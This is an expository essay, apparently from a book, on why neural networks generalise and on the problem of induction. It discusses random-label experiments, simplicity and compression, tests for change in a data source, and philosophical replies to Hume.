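Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) started the present debate with an experiment in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They trained several networks to sort the 50,000 small training photographs in the CIFAR-10 collection into ten kinds, such as cats, ships and trucks. They then replaced every label with a random one and trained the same networks again with the same settings. They repeated the experiment with 1.28 million ImageNet photographs of 1,000 kinds. The table shows the percentage of photographs that each network labelled correctly.

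| Network | Training photographs, true labels | Fresh photographs, true labels | Training photographs, random labels | Fresh photographs, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (CIFAR-10) | 100 | 85.8 | 100 | 9.8 |
| AlexNet (CIFAR-10) | 100 | 76.1 | 99.8 | 9.9 |
| Plain network with three hidden layers (CIFAR-10) | 100 | 52.4 | 100 | 10.5 |
| Inception V3 (ImageNet) | 99.5 | 59.8 | 95.2 | 0.1 |

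The networks trained on random labels learned those labels almost perfectly, but they did no better than random guessing on new photographs. Random guessing is correct about 10 per cent of the time on CIFAR-10 and 0.1 per cent on ImageNet.

If a network can fit nearly any assignment of ten labels to 50,000 photographs, its candidate set contains at least about 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ hypotheses. Even if the set is no larger, the survival bound only limits a surviving hypothesis's error rate to just over 90 per cent, which is no better than guessing. Testing on fresh photographs is far more informative, because a hypothesis that is right about one photograph in ten has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting three fresh ones right.

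The survival bound might still apply if training could reach only a small part of this huge set, but the random labels are evidence against this, as Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*. If training could reach only a small set of hypotheses, almost certainly none of them would have fitted random labels, just as no rule survives for long in the coin-toss world.

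Regularization, which trades fit for simplicity, doesn't explain the success either. Zhang and colleagues switched it off for the runs in the table. Turning it on raised the small Inception network's accuracy on new photographs only to about 89 per cent. It raised Inception V3's accuracy more, from 60 to 78 per cent, but 60 per cent was already far above chance.

For any one network, only the labels differed between the two runs, so an explanation of its success has to involve the true labels. It also has to involve the network, because three networks that fitted the true CIFAR-10 labels perfectly had scores ranging from 52 to 86 per cent on new photographs.

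Random labels don't remove all the regularity from the data, because the photographs stay the same. According to *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020), networks trained with random labels still learn properties of the photographs, which can help or hinder later training on other photographs.

### How a rule can fit wrong records and still predict well

Neural networks often predict well even when they fit every example they were trained on, including the mistaken ones. Sterkenburg and colleagues call this *benign interpolation*. Statisticians used to expect that a rule that fit its examples this closely would predict badly.

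The mushroom learner could do the same. Suppose the white-gill rule is always right, but the expert's assistant has recorded the wrong answer for 100 of the learner's 1,000 mushrooms. The learner adopts the white-gill rule with 100 exceptions, each for a mushroom of exactly the same weight, size and colouring as one of those 100. Her rule agrees with all 1,000 records, and it predicts almost as well as the white-gill rule because she will hardly ever find another mushroom that matches an exception exactly. The memorised rule fits the records equally well but predicts badly.

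Her perfect record still overstates how well she will do. If the assistant keeps making mistakes at the same rate, no rule can agree with more than about 90 per cent of his future records. The gap between her past and future agreement will therefore be at least about 10 percentage points, however many mushrooms she has seen. No theorem can guarantee a smaller gap, so a theory that relies on showing the gap is small can't explain why her rule predicts well.

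Zhang and colleagues found something similar when they randomized only some of the labels. The networks fitted every training label, right or wrong, and their error rate on new photographs rose steadily with the share of random labels instead of jumping to chance level.

Even when a network already fits every example, making it larger can improve its predictions. Sterkenburg and colleagues describe experiments from 2019 in which the error rate on new cases first fell as the candidate set grew, then rose until the set was just rich enough to fit all the examples, and then fell again. This may be because a set that is barely rich enough contains few hypotheses that fit, and these may be very contorted. A larger set also contains smoother ones, and training may tend to find those.

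### Whether real data are simple

Many researchers therefore explain the success of neural networks by saying that training tends to produce simple hypotheses among the many that fit, and that real data mostly follow simple patterns. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023), Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues looked for evidence of both claims. They counted data as simple if a short computer program can reproduce them.

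A standard compression program reduced a large collection of Amazon reviews to 393 megabytes. When the data was shuffled first, the compressed file was 837 megabytes, so much of the saving came from the order of the text. Shuffling made less difference to a collection of recorded speech, which compressed to 8.4 gigabytes in its original order and 9.7 gigabytes when shuffled.

Labels can be compressed too. Suppose someone wants to send the 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels to a friend who already has the photographs. A plain list takes about 166,000 bits. If they both have a network that gives the right label a probability of 90 per cent every time, a code that uses fewer bits for more probable labels needs only about 0.15 bits per label, or 7,600 bits in total. The sender also has to describe the network, so the method saves space if the description takes less than about 158,000 bits.

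Goldblum and colleagues trained networks in a form that allows such short descriptions, and used them to compress the labels of CIFAR-10 and of most of the tabular datasets they tried. Random labels can almost never be compressed like this, because there are far fewer short descriptions than possible labellings. At most about one labelling in 500,000 has a description even 20 bits shorter than the plain list. It is therefore practically certain that the true labels did not come from anything like coin tosses.

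Goldblum and colleagues tested whether networks favour simple patterns. They turned rows of tables, such as tables of airline delays, into images with one pixel for each entry. Networks designed for photographs still learned to predict the labels well, though the images looked nothing like photographs. They also had language models produce sequences of 100 symbols of two kinds, and measured each sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest block that produces it when repeated. Random sequences scored 98.36 on average, untrained models about 98.00, and models trained on text between 46 and 61.

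The difference between untrained models and chance is tiny, but too consistent to be luck. The average hides part of the effect, since in sequences of only ten symbols the most repetitive ones were much more common than expected by chance. Still, on this measure, most of the preference for repetition came from training on text, which is itself repetitive.

### Simplicity as data compression

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats training as a search for the shortest complete description of the labels. This description consists of a rule and whatever information someone who knows the rule still needs to recover the labels.

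Suppose a simple rule takes 100 bits to describe, plus 0.5 bits for each label, while a complicated rule takes 1,000 bits, plus 0.2 bits for each label. A learner who minimizes the total number of bits would use the simple rule for up to 3,000 examples and the complicated one after that.

Marty and colleagues tested this by training networks to classify images of handwritten digits as above or below 5. The networks could use the digit's shape, its colour or a small pattern at the image's edge. Colour and edge pattern helped predict the answer only because the researchers had made the images that way. In one set-up, networks relied on colour when they had few examples and on shape when they had more. In another, they relied on shape at first and later on the edge patterns, which predicted the answer better but took many examples to learn. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation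 of 0.976, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship.

A preference for simplicity can thus lead to a rule that fails when the source changes. A network that relies on colour will do badly if someone recolours the digits. More examples fix this problem in the first set-up, but in the second they eventually make the network rely less on the digit's shape, the only reliable guide.

Marty and colleagues estimated the length of a rule's description from how quickly a network learned it from examples. "Simple" here therefore means roughly "easy for this kind of network to learn", and the experiment doesn't show that these rules are simple in any absolute sense.

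### Whether simple rules are more likely to be right

Even if training favours simple rules, it doesn't follow that simple rules predict well. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that explanations based on this preference get their plausibility from an older theory about something else. The older theorems show that a learner who chooses from a low-capacity set of hypotheses will probably do about as well on new cases as on her examples. The newer explanations rely on the simplicity of individual hypotheses, and Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem that connects this to accuracy. The claim that simple hypotheses predict better is therefore a substantial assumption about the world, though calling it "Occam's razor" can make it look like a familiar principle of method.

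One of Zhang and colleagues' results supports their caution. A common measure of simplicity is the *norm*, which is small when a model's parameters are small overall. They fitted a model to handwritten digits in two ways. With the raw images, it had a norm of about 220 and an error rate of 1.2 per cent. After a standard transformation of the images, the model was less simple by this measure, with a norm of 390, but its error rate fell to 0.6 per cent.

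The description-length bound is a candidate for the missing theorem because it gives a better guarantee for rules with shorter descriptions. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that such bounds are useful only if the rules that fit the data happen to be short in a language chosen beforehand, and that whether they are depends on the problem.

Even so, the compression results are useful. If a network's short description, in a language fixed in advance, reproduces most of the labels, that is a fact about those labels, not an assumption. If later cases come from the same source, the bound then gives a guarantee about them. Goldblum and colleagues calculated such guarantees for the tables they had turned into images, and the guarantees came close to the error rates measured on fresh cases.

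It remains unexplained why such a short rule existed. Sterkenburg and colleagues allow that the success of machine learning might be evidence that the world is simple. But if our only reason to believe the world is simple is that networks succeed, we can't then use its simplicity to explain their success.

### Whether universal induction closes the gap

Ebtekar and colleagues ask Goldblum and colleagues a similar question: "low complexity relative to what, and why"? Past success alone can't justify a preference for simple rules, as in the example of the eleventh wood. They therefore argue that any explanation of why networks predict well has to start from *Solomonoff induction*, a method Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964.

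The method combines the predictions of all possible computer programs. Each program starts with a weight that halves with every extra bit of its length, and gains or loses weight according to how well it predicts. The penalty for a prediction is one bit if it gave what happened a probability of a half, two bits if it gave a quarter, and so on. If some program of 1,000 bits predicts a sequence well, the method's total penalty is at most about 1,000 bits higher than that program's. Over a million predictions, that difference averages at most about a thousandth of a bit per prediction.

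A program's length depends on the language it is written in, so Ebtekar and colleagues let the programs consult all the information the learner already has. A program then counts as short if it is easy to specify given that information. They prove that another method can do much better than the learner's only if it contains information about the data that she lacks.

This is a reason to prefer one method to others, but it doesn't explain why any method should succeed. In the coin-toss world the theorem still holds, but every method predicts badly. Ebtekar and colleagues accept that they can't be sure the method will predict accurately.

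No computer can carry out the method exactly, and Sterkenburg argues, building on an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam, that no computable method could do the same job. For any method that a computer can carry out, we can write a program that always produces whichever symbol that method considers less likely. The resulting sequence follows a definite rule, but the method will never learn to predict it. A real network can therefore at most approximate a universal learner, and Ebtekar and colleagues describe the evidence that current AI systems do so as preliminary.

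### Regularity that people help to create

Another explanation is that people make data simpler by the way they collect and classify them. Sterkenburg and colleagues suggest this alternative to the claim that the world itself is simple, but they don't commit to it.

Suppose a museum throws away any mushrooms that are rotten, half eaten, atypical or hard to identify. A learner may then find a short rule that works for the whole collection, partly because the curators have removed the cases that would complicate it. The curators don't have to plan this or know the rule. Sterkenburg and colleagues stress that people don't put the patterns in by hand, since an image network receives only the colour values of the pixels. They also note that people's role in preparing the data varies, and is small for text from the internet, for example.

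This kind of regularity can disappear outside the collection, so the museum's rule may fail in the woods, where many mushrooms are rotten or half eaten.

Other regularities in the data come from the things people photograph. In *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, Batterman and Woodward (2025) trace the success of image networks to particular features of photographs rather than to simplicity in general. They draw on work from the 1990s by Daniel Ruderman and William Bialek, who photographed trees, rocks and a stream in a New Jersey park. When Ruderman and Bialek replaced each block of pixels with its average, which is like zooming out, the distribution of contrast kept the same shape for blocks up to 32 pixels wide.

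Ruderman showed that a simple world would produce the same kind of pattern. He imagined cardboard shapes of many sizes, each painted a single shade of grey, dropped at random on the ground so that they overlap. Neighbouring points usually lie on the same shape and so have the same brightness, which changes only at the edges. Real photographs are similar because they show solid objects that partly hide one another.

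This may help explain why networks that fitted the CIFAR-10 labels equally well performed differently on new photographs. The Inception and AlexNet designs process small patches of neighbouring pixels together, while the plain network has no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours.

Batterman and Woodward also point out that few photographs show anything halfway between a cat and a dog, which makes the two easier to tell apart. Nature and people probably both contribute to this. There are no animals halfway between cats and dogs, but people also chose to sort photographs by kind of animal. Sorting them by the animal's mood, for example, might have produced many more borderline cases.

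### What the success is evidence of

When a network correctly labels 86 per cent of 10,000 new photographs, luck is not a plausible explanation. The result is strong evidence that the labels depend on the photographs in a regular way, and that the network has learned enough of the pattern to predict well. If the same photographs were labelled at random, no pattern would help anyone predict the next label. Success therefore shows regularity in the relation between the cases and the answers being predicted, and even a domain full of regularities contains many questions that nobody can answer by learning from examples.

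The problems on which networks succeed are also not a random sample of all problems. People choose tasks that they think a network can learn, and tend to abandon those it can't. Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not hold for all data. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite work from 2025 which found that the usual preference for simplicity suits images but suits some other tasks less well, including learning from tables. Batterman and Woodward expect that current networks may fail on data without the structure they describe. Such a failure would not show that the data follow no pattern, because there might be one that the network can't find, as there is in the output of a good cipher.

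## Whether the assumptions can themselves be tested or justified

If a network correctly labels thousands of new photographs, that is good evidence that the labels follow a pattern it can learn. The mushroom learner can get the same kind of evidence about her woods by trying a rule on new mushrooms. In both cases, this evidence applies to later examples only if the source stays the same. She can therefore test learnable regularity if she takes the same-source assumption for granted, but it is harder to say how she could test or justify that assumption.

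### Betting that something has changed

She can at least check whether the woods have changed so far. The mathematician Vladimir Vovk and his colleagues developed tests in which the tester makes imaginary bets against the claim that the order of the cases doesn't matter. If the cases come independently from one unchanging source, their order doesn't matter, so evidence that it does is evidence against the same-source assumption. A simple version for a season of ten walks works like this:

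1. The learner starts with £10 of play money in ten pots of £1. She opens one pot at the start of each walk and keeps betting with it for the rest of the season.
2. She weighs each new mushroom and ranks it by weight among all those she has picked so far. If order doesn't matter, the newest mushroom is equally likely to have any place in the ranking, so it has an even chance of being in the heavier half. (She tosses a coin to settle ties and middle places.)
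3. She bets half the money in every open pot, at even odds, that the new mushroom is in the heavier half. Each open pot grows by half if she wins and shrinks by half if she loses.
4. If her total ever reaches £1,000, she concludes that something has changed.

If order doesn't matter, every bet is fair, so her average total stays at £10 however long she plays. Suppose she always stops when she reaches £1,000. If that happened in more than one season in 100, her average would be above £10. The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 1 per cent, even though she checks her total after every mushroom.

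Suppose a heavier species appears just before the sixth walk, and nine out of ten new mushrooms are in the heavier half. The pot she opens on that walk typically grows by about 34 per cent with each mushroom and reaches £1,000 after about 24.

Smaller changes are much harder to detect. If only 55 per cent of the new mushrooms are in the heavier half, betting half the pot each time loses money in the long run. The best bet is a tenth of the pot, and even then a single pot would typically take about 1,400 mushrooms to grow from £1 to £1,000. A season without an alarm therefore doesn't show that nothing has changed.

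A test based on weight can also miss a change in colour, and no test based on appearance would have helped the immigrants who mistook death caps for paddy straw mushrooms. To detect a change in the right answers, the learner needs an expert to keep identifying mushrooms for her. The test also misses some kinds of dependence. In the earlier example of ravens with an even chance of all being the same colour, the order of the ravens doesn't matter, so the bets stay fair.

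The computer scientist Adam Klivans and two colleagues proposed another kind of test in 2024, for a learner whose mushrooms from home are already identified but whose samples from a new forest are not. Their method must give her either a rule that works well in the forest or no rule at all, and it must nearly always give her one if the two places have the same mix of mushrooms. This could protect her in a forest she has already sampled. But she still has to assume that some candidate rule does well in both places, because she can't tell from unidentified mushrooms whether the right answers have changed.

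None of these tests can detect a change that hasn't begun. Until 2030, every test on emeralds will give the same results whether they are going to stay green or turn blue. Even after a change begins, the tests can detect it only once the learner has picked enough of the new mushrooms, and she may have eaten some by then.

### Hume's circle

Suppose the learner has run her test for 40 seasons without an alarm, and that it would have detected any serious change. By the rule of three, she could conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the chance of a serious change in any one season is at most about 7.5 per cent, but only by assuming that the seasons are independent cases from one unchanging source. She would then be using the same-source assumption about seasons to support the same-source assumption about mushrooms. She could look for support in the records of older woods, but she would then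 need to assume that her own woods will behave as those did.

A learner's evidence that the source of her data will stay the same is that it has stayed the same so far, but that is evidence about the future only if the future resembles the past. Sterkenburg and Grünwald suggest that this circularity was the new part of Hume's argument. Others could already see that logic alone doesn't guarantee that induction will work, but Hume added that experience can't guarantee it either.

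The circle matters because people can defend absurd methods in the same way. For example, someone might always expect long-standing patterns to break, and her predictions might fail for 40 seasons. By her own method, those failures are a reason to expect success next season. If the learner may defend her method by using it, this person may do the same.

The computer scientist Tom Mitchell proposed simply assuming that a hypothesis that does well on a large enough set of examples will also do well on unobserved ones. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, report the criticism that this assumption is circular, since our reason for believing it is that it has worked before. They also note that it is close to Hume's principle that nature is uniform.

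The survival argument improves on Mitchell's proposal because it derives a similar conclusion from narrower assumptions about the source. The learner can look for past violations of these assumptions, as she does when she bets on weights, but she can't observe whether they will hold next year.

### Whether the theorem is circular too

In *Machine Learning Beyond Statistical Consistency for Hybrid AI*, Jinsook Kim and Jinho Kang argue that learning theory's guarantee is circular when the thing to be learned is a true probability. They say a machine has learned something only if it can derive it from mathematics, definitions and its record of observations. No finite record implies that the cases are independent and come from one distribution, so in their view a derivation that assumes this doesn't count as learning.

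Kim and Kang extend their charge of circularity to learning probabilities. Suppose the learner wants to know the probability that the next mushroom will be poisonous, given everything that has happened so far. Her forecast is wrong if it differs from this probability. But the expert can only tell her whether the mushroom is poisonous, and either answer could occur if the true probability were 0.3, 0.5 or 0.9. To measure her error rate, she would have to know the true probability at each stage, which is what she set out to learn. They argue that she can avoid this only by assuming that the probability is the same at every stage, which is already a claim about what she is trying to learn.

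This doesn't apply to the white-gill rule. The rule predicts "edible" or "poisonous", and the expert's answer shows whether it was right, so we can count its mistakes without knowing a true probability.

The argument is doubtful even for probabilities. The proof applies the same-distribution assumption to the true probabilities and infers that they are all equal. This step seems to be a mistake, because throws of a die have the same distribution without all showing the same number. Even if the learner does assume that the probabilities are all equal, she hasn't assumed their value and can estimate it from her observations. If each mushroom independently has the same unknown chance of being poisonous, the share of poisonous ones among 10,000 will be within 2 percentage points of that chance with a probability of more than 99.9%.

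Kim and Kang reply that the guarantee does not depend on the observations, since it holds whatever the record contains. That is true, but the estimate does depend on them, just as a thermometer's reading depends on the temperature even though its certificate of accuracy is valid at any temperature in its range.

They also accept that the standard derivation is valid, so their argument doesn't challenge the conditional claim that the bound holds if the cases are independent and the source is fixed. It does count against anyone who claims to know, from a finite record alone, that the bound will hold for future cases, and this objection is essentially Hume's.

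Their own example of successful learning supports this reading. They imagine a collection of every sentence that people have used up to a certain time. A machine can find the probability of any sentence in it by counting, with no assumption about the source. But by then it has seen everything it has to predict. They acknowledge that this result doesn't cover new sentences, which they leave as an open problem.

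### Explaining success without proving it will last

Valiant accepts the two assumptions without trying to prove them. He uses them to explain why people have succeeded in generalising, as children do when they recognise new chairs.

This is a good explanation of how induction can work at all. It is less useful for judging whether induction will work tomorrow, because it explains only past success. Past success also doesn't prove that both assumptions held, because Littlestone's learner, which eliminates every candidate that makes a mistake, can do well without a stable mix of cases.

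### One large assumption or many small ones

Sober thinks Hume made a logical mistake in supposing that all inductive inferences need the same assumption. Even if every inductive inference needs some assumption, it doesn't follow that they all need the same one, just as everybody has a mother but no one woman is the mother of everybody. A learner who expects white-gilled mushrooms to stay poisonous relies on facts about fungi, while an astronomer who predicts an eclipse relies on facts about orbits and could be right even if the mushrooms stopped being poisonous.

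If Sober is right, nobody has to defend the claim that nature in general is uniform, but he points out that each smaller assumption still needs support. The learner may say that white-gilled mushrooms will stay poisonous because a species keeps its chemistry from year to year. Biologists know that from observation, but inferring it required further assumptions about how inheritance works. The circular justification has therefore become a regress, in which each assumption depends on others that also need support.

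The philosopher Samir Okasha finds the regress less troubling than the circle. In Hume's picture, all our inductive reasoning rests on one assumption that nobody can test, whereas in Sober's we can question each assumption separately while relying on others. Sterkenburg and Grünwald don't think this settles the matter, but they agree that Sober's picture is closer to real research, where people argue about particular assumptions rather than the uniformity of nature.

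All the assumptions have something in common, but it is too weak to support any particular prediction. Each implies that something will be the same later as it was before, and Strevens remarks that merely to suppose a regularity linking the things we observe is to suppose a kind of uniformity in nature. But emeralds that turn blue in 2030 also stay the same in one respect, because they remain grue. Predictions therefore depend on the specific assumptions, as Sober says.

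The philosopher John Norton goes further and denies that induction has any universal rules. In his best-known example, a chemist who finds that a few samples of bismuth melt at 271 °C may conclude that all bismuth does. Finding that a few samples of wax melt at the same temperature doesn't support the same conclusion about all wax. The two inferences have the same form, but samples of an element such as bismuth generally melt at the same temperature, while waxes are mixtures that vary.

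In *The Material Theory of Induction*, Norton argues that the rules of probability are also justified by the facts of particular situations, and may not apply where the facts are different. Suppose someone has no idea which of three horses will win, and so accepts a £1 bet at even odds on each. Whichever horse wins, she gains £1 on that bet and loses £1 on each of the other two. Many philosophers conclude from examples like this that a rational person's degrees of belief must always obey the rules of probability. Norton replies that the example shows only how to reason at a racetrack, or in other places, such as insurance markets, where people have to put a price on uncertainty.

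On this view, the learner may multiply 0.95 by itself 100 times because of facts about how mushrooms grow and how she picks them. That seems right, and it explains why an expert who steered her past certain mushrooms would invalidate the calculation. But she learned most of these facts by induction. The philosopher Thomas Kelly has made this objection to Norton, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald doubt that Norton can escape the regress. The philosopher Marc Lange gives examples from the history of science in which researchers made inductive inferences with very little background theory.

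### Trusting the method instead of the result

Harman and Kulkarni instead ask which methods of inference are reliable and under what conditions. Statistical learning theory gives exact answers, which depend on the same-source assumption and, for the stronger results, a candidate set of limited capacity. Harman and Kulkarni don't need to show that any particular conclusion is true or even probable.

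Strevens criticised this approach in the journal *Abstracta*. He interprets it as justifying methods but not the beliefs they produce, though he admits that this goes beyond what its proponents explicitly wrote. He compares the beliefs to the wood shavings left on the floor after a satisfying piece of carpentry. In his example, an airline passenger wants to trust the theory behind a particular aircraft, and knowing that the methods are good in general may not reassure them.

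He adds that the theory isn't even designed to produce true beliefs. Suppose that 20 per cent of mushrooms with a certain description are poisonous, and the learner can't tell which. The rule with the fewest mistakes classifies them all as edible. The method can succeed perfectly by leading her to that rule, even though she can be fairly sure the rule is false.

The difference between a guarantee of eventual success and a guarantee about probabilities matters in the passenger's case, although Strevens treats the two alike and says that nothing in his argument depends on the difference. Unlike a guarantee of eventual success, the survival bound specifies how many observations are enough, such as 370 mushrooms for a learner with a million candidates. If engineers had tested their theory in this way, they could tell the passenger about a risk that applies now. That risk would be calculated before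 the tests, so base rates could still matter.

His complaint is more justified against methods such as the nearest-neighbour rule. With enough observations, a suitable version of this rule comes arbitrarily close to the best possible error rate for any fixed source, but no single number of observations is enough for every source. A learner who trusts the rule only because of this guarantee doesn't know whether she has made enough observations.

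### Methods that succeed if any method can

Other philosophers argue that we should use induction even if we can't show that it will work, because we have nothing to lose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an ornithologist who wants to know whether all ravens are black. A bold ornithologist says yes after the first black raven and changes her mind if she ever sees one of another colour, so she eventually gives the right answer and keeps to it, whatever colour the ravens she sees are. A sceptical one never says yes because the next raven might be white, so if they are all black she never gives an answer.

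The argument is compatible with a white raven following any number of black ones. It also gives a reason to prefer green to grue without appealing to simplicity. Someone who predicts that emeralds will stay green until she sees a blue one will end up with the right hypothesis whether they stay green or turn blue at some date, but someone who always predicts that emeralds are about to turn blue will never reach the right answer if they stay green. People who think in terms of grue and bleen would have to agree, since the argument doesn't depend on vocabulary.

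The argument depends on which possibilities we take seriously, and for some other sets of possibilities the same reasoning favours grue. It also applies only to what each method eventually concludes. The bold ornithologist never knows whether she has already reached the right answer, so the argument gives her no particular confidence about the next raven.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach made a similar case in the 1930s. Suppose the learner wants to know what share of mushrooms is edible in the long run. Reichenbach's rule is to estimate it by the share observed so far. If the observed share settles on some value, the estimates must too, because they are the observed shares. If it never settles, there is no long-run share for any method to find.

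This requires no assumption that nature is uniform, but it also supports far too many rules. The learner could add 30 percentage points to the observed share until she had seen a million mushrooms, then use the observed share unchanged. Her estimates would eventually settle on the same value, but they could be badly wrong for the rest of her life.

The philosopher Gerhard Schurz has revived the idea with better mathematics. He recommends combining prediction methods according to their past success rather than defending a single method. Suppose the learner can consult eight forecasters, who might include a biologist and an astrologer. She gives them equal weight at first, and after each mushroom she multiplies each forecaster's weight by the probability that forecaster had given to what happened. Her next forecast is the weighted average of theirs.

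The probability she gives to any whole sequence of results is then the average of the forecasters' eight probabilities for it, so it is at least an eighth of the highest one. If forecasts are penalised in bits, as in Solomonoff induction, her total penalty is at most three bits more than the best forecaster's. Sterkenburg proves the general version, in which the limit depends only on the best forecaster's starting weight. This limit holds for every possible sequence, even if the source changes constantly.

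Schurz starts from a theorem that this way of combining forecasters will do nearly as well as the best of them. He then notes that forecasters who use induction have done better than astrologers so far, so the combined method now gives them most of the weight. He argues that this avoids Hume's circle, because the reason for following past success is the theorem and not past success itself.

The first step is sound, and it is probably the best reply to Hume that assumes nothing about the world. But it guarantees much less than the learner wants. Suppose she consults two forecasters about emeralds, one certain that they will stay green and one certain that they will turn blue in 2030. Both have perfect records, so they keep equal weights, and her forecast for the first emerald of 2030 is fifty-fifty. Her loss on that forecast will be one bit, the most the theorem allows, and after that she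 will follow whichever forecaster was right.

The theorem thus limits how much she can lose in total by listening to the wrong forecasters, but she can't use it to decide which one to believe about the next case. That may be enough for a weather forecaster, because no single mistake matters much. But someone choosing which mushrooms to eat could die from one mistake before she changes her mind. And if all the forecasters are poor, as they must be in the coin-toss world, she will do nearly as well as the best of them but still do poorly.

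### Assuming only that there is some structure

Solomonoff induction gives the learner a definite forecast for 2030. It treats every computer program as a forecaster and gives shorter programs more weight at the start. Rathmanner and Hutter argue that it essentially solves the problem of induction, assuming only that the environment has some structure, which nobody has to specify. It doesn't need the same-source assumption either, because a program can describe a source that changes.

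They assume structure because our world is plainly full of it and methods that exploit it have worked well in practice. This is hard to dispute, but as an answer to Hume it has the fault that critics found in Mitchell's assumption. It infers from the structure we have seen that what we haven't seen will also be structured.

The assumption is also stronger than it sounds. Sterkenburg points out that the method's guarantee covers only sequences that some computable process, possibly involving chance, could produce. This class is very broad, but as the statistician Mark Schervish remarked, nature may not share the computational limits of statisticians. It is hard to see how anyone could check that nature produces only such sequences.

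Sterkenburg considers whether Reichenbach's approach could help. Perhaps the methods people can use are limited to what is computable, even if nature isn't. It would then be enough for Solomonoff induction to do nearly as well as any computable method, and a version that combines all of them does. But this combined method isn't computable, so by the same standard no one can use it.

Its defenders can reply that longer and longer calculations approximate Solomonoff's own version. But a forecaster has to stop calculating eventually, and she can't tell from the calculation how close she is to the final answer. If her rule for stopping is computable, so is her method, and Putnam's argument shows that it will fail on some computable sequences. If the rule isn't computable, she again has a method she can't carry out.

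Even an ideal user of the method would have to choose a programming language. In the earlier example, the grue hypothesis took 200 bits more to state in our language than the green one. If its program is also 200 bits longer in the chosen programming language, the method starts with odds of about 10⁶⁰ to 1 in favour of green. Those odds don't change before 2030, because both hypotheses fit every emerald seen until then. In a language that reverses the two lengths, the odds are 10⁶⁰ to 1 in favour of grue. Two people using these different languages could both follow the method perfectly, agree about every emerald examined before 2030, and be almost certain of opposite colours for the first one seen after that.
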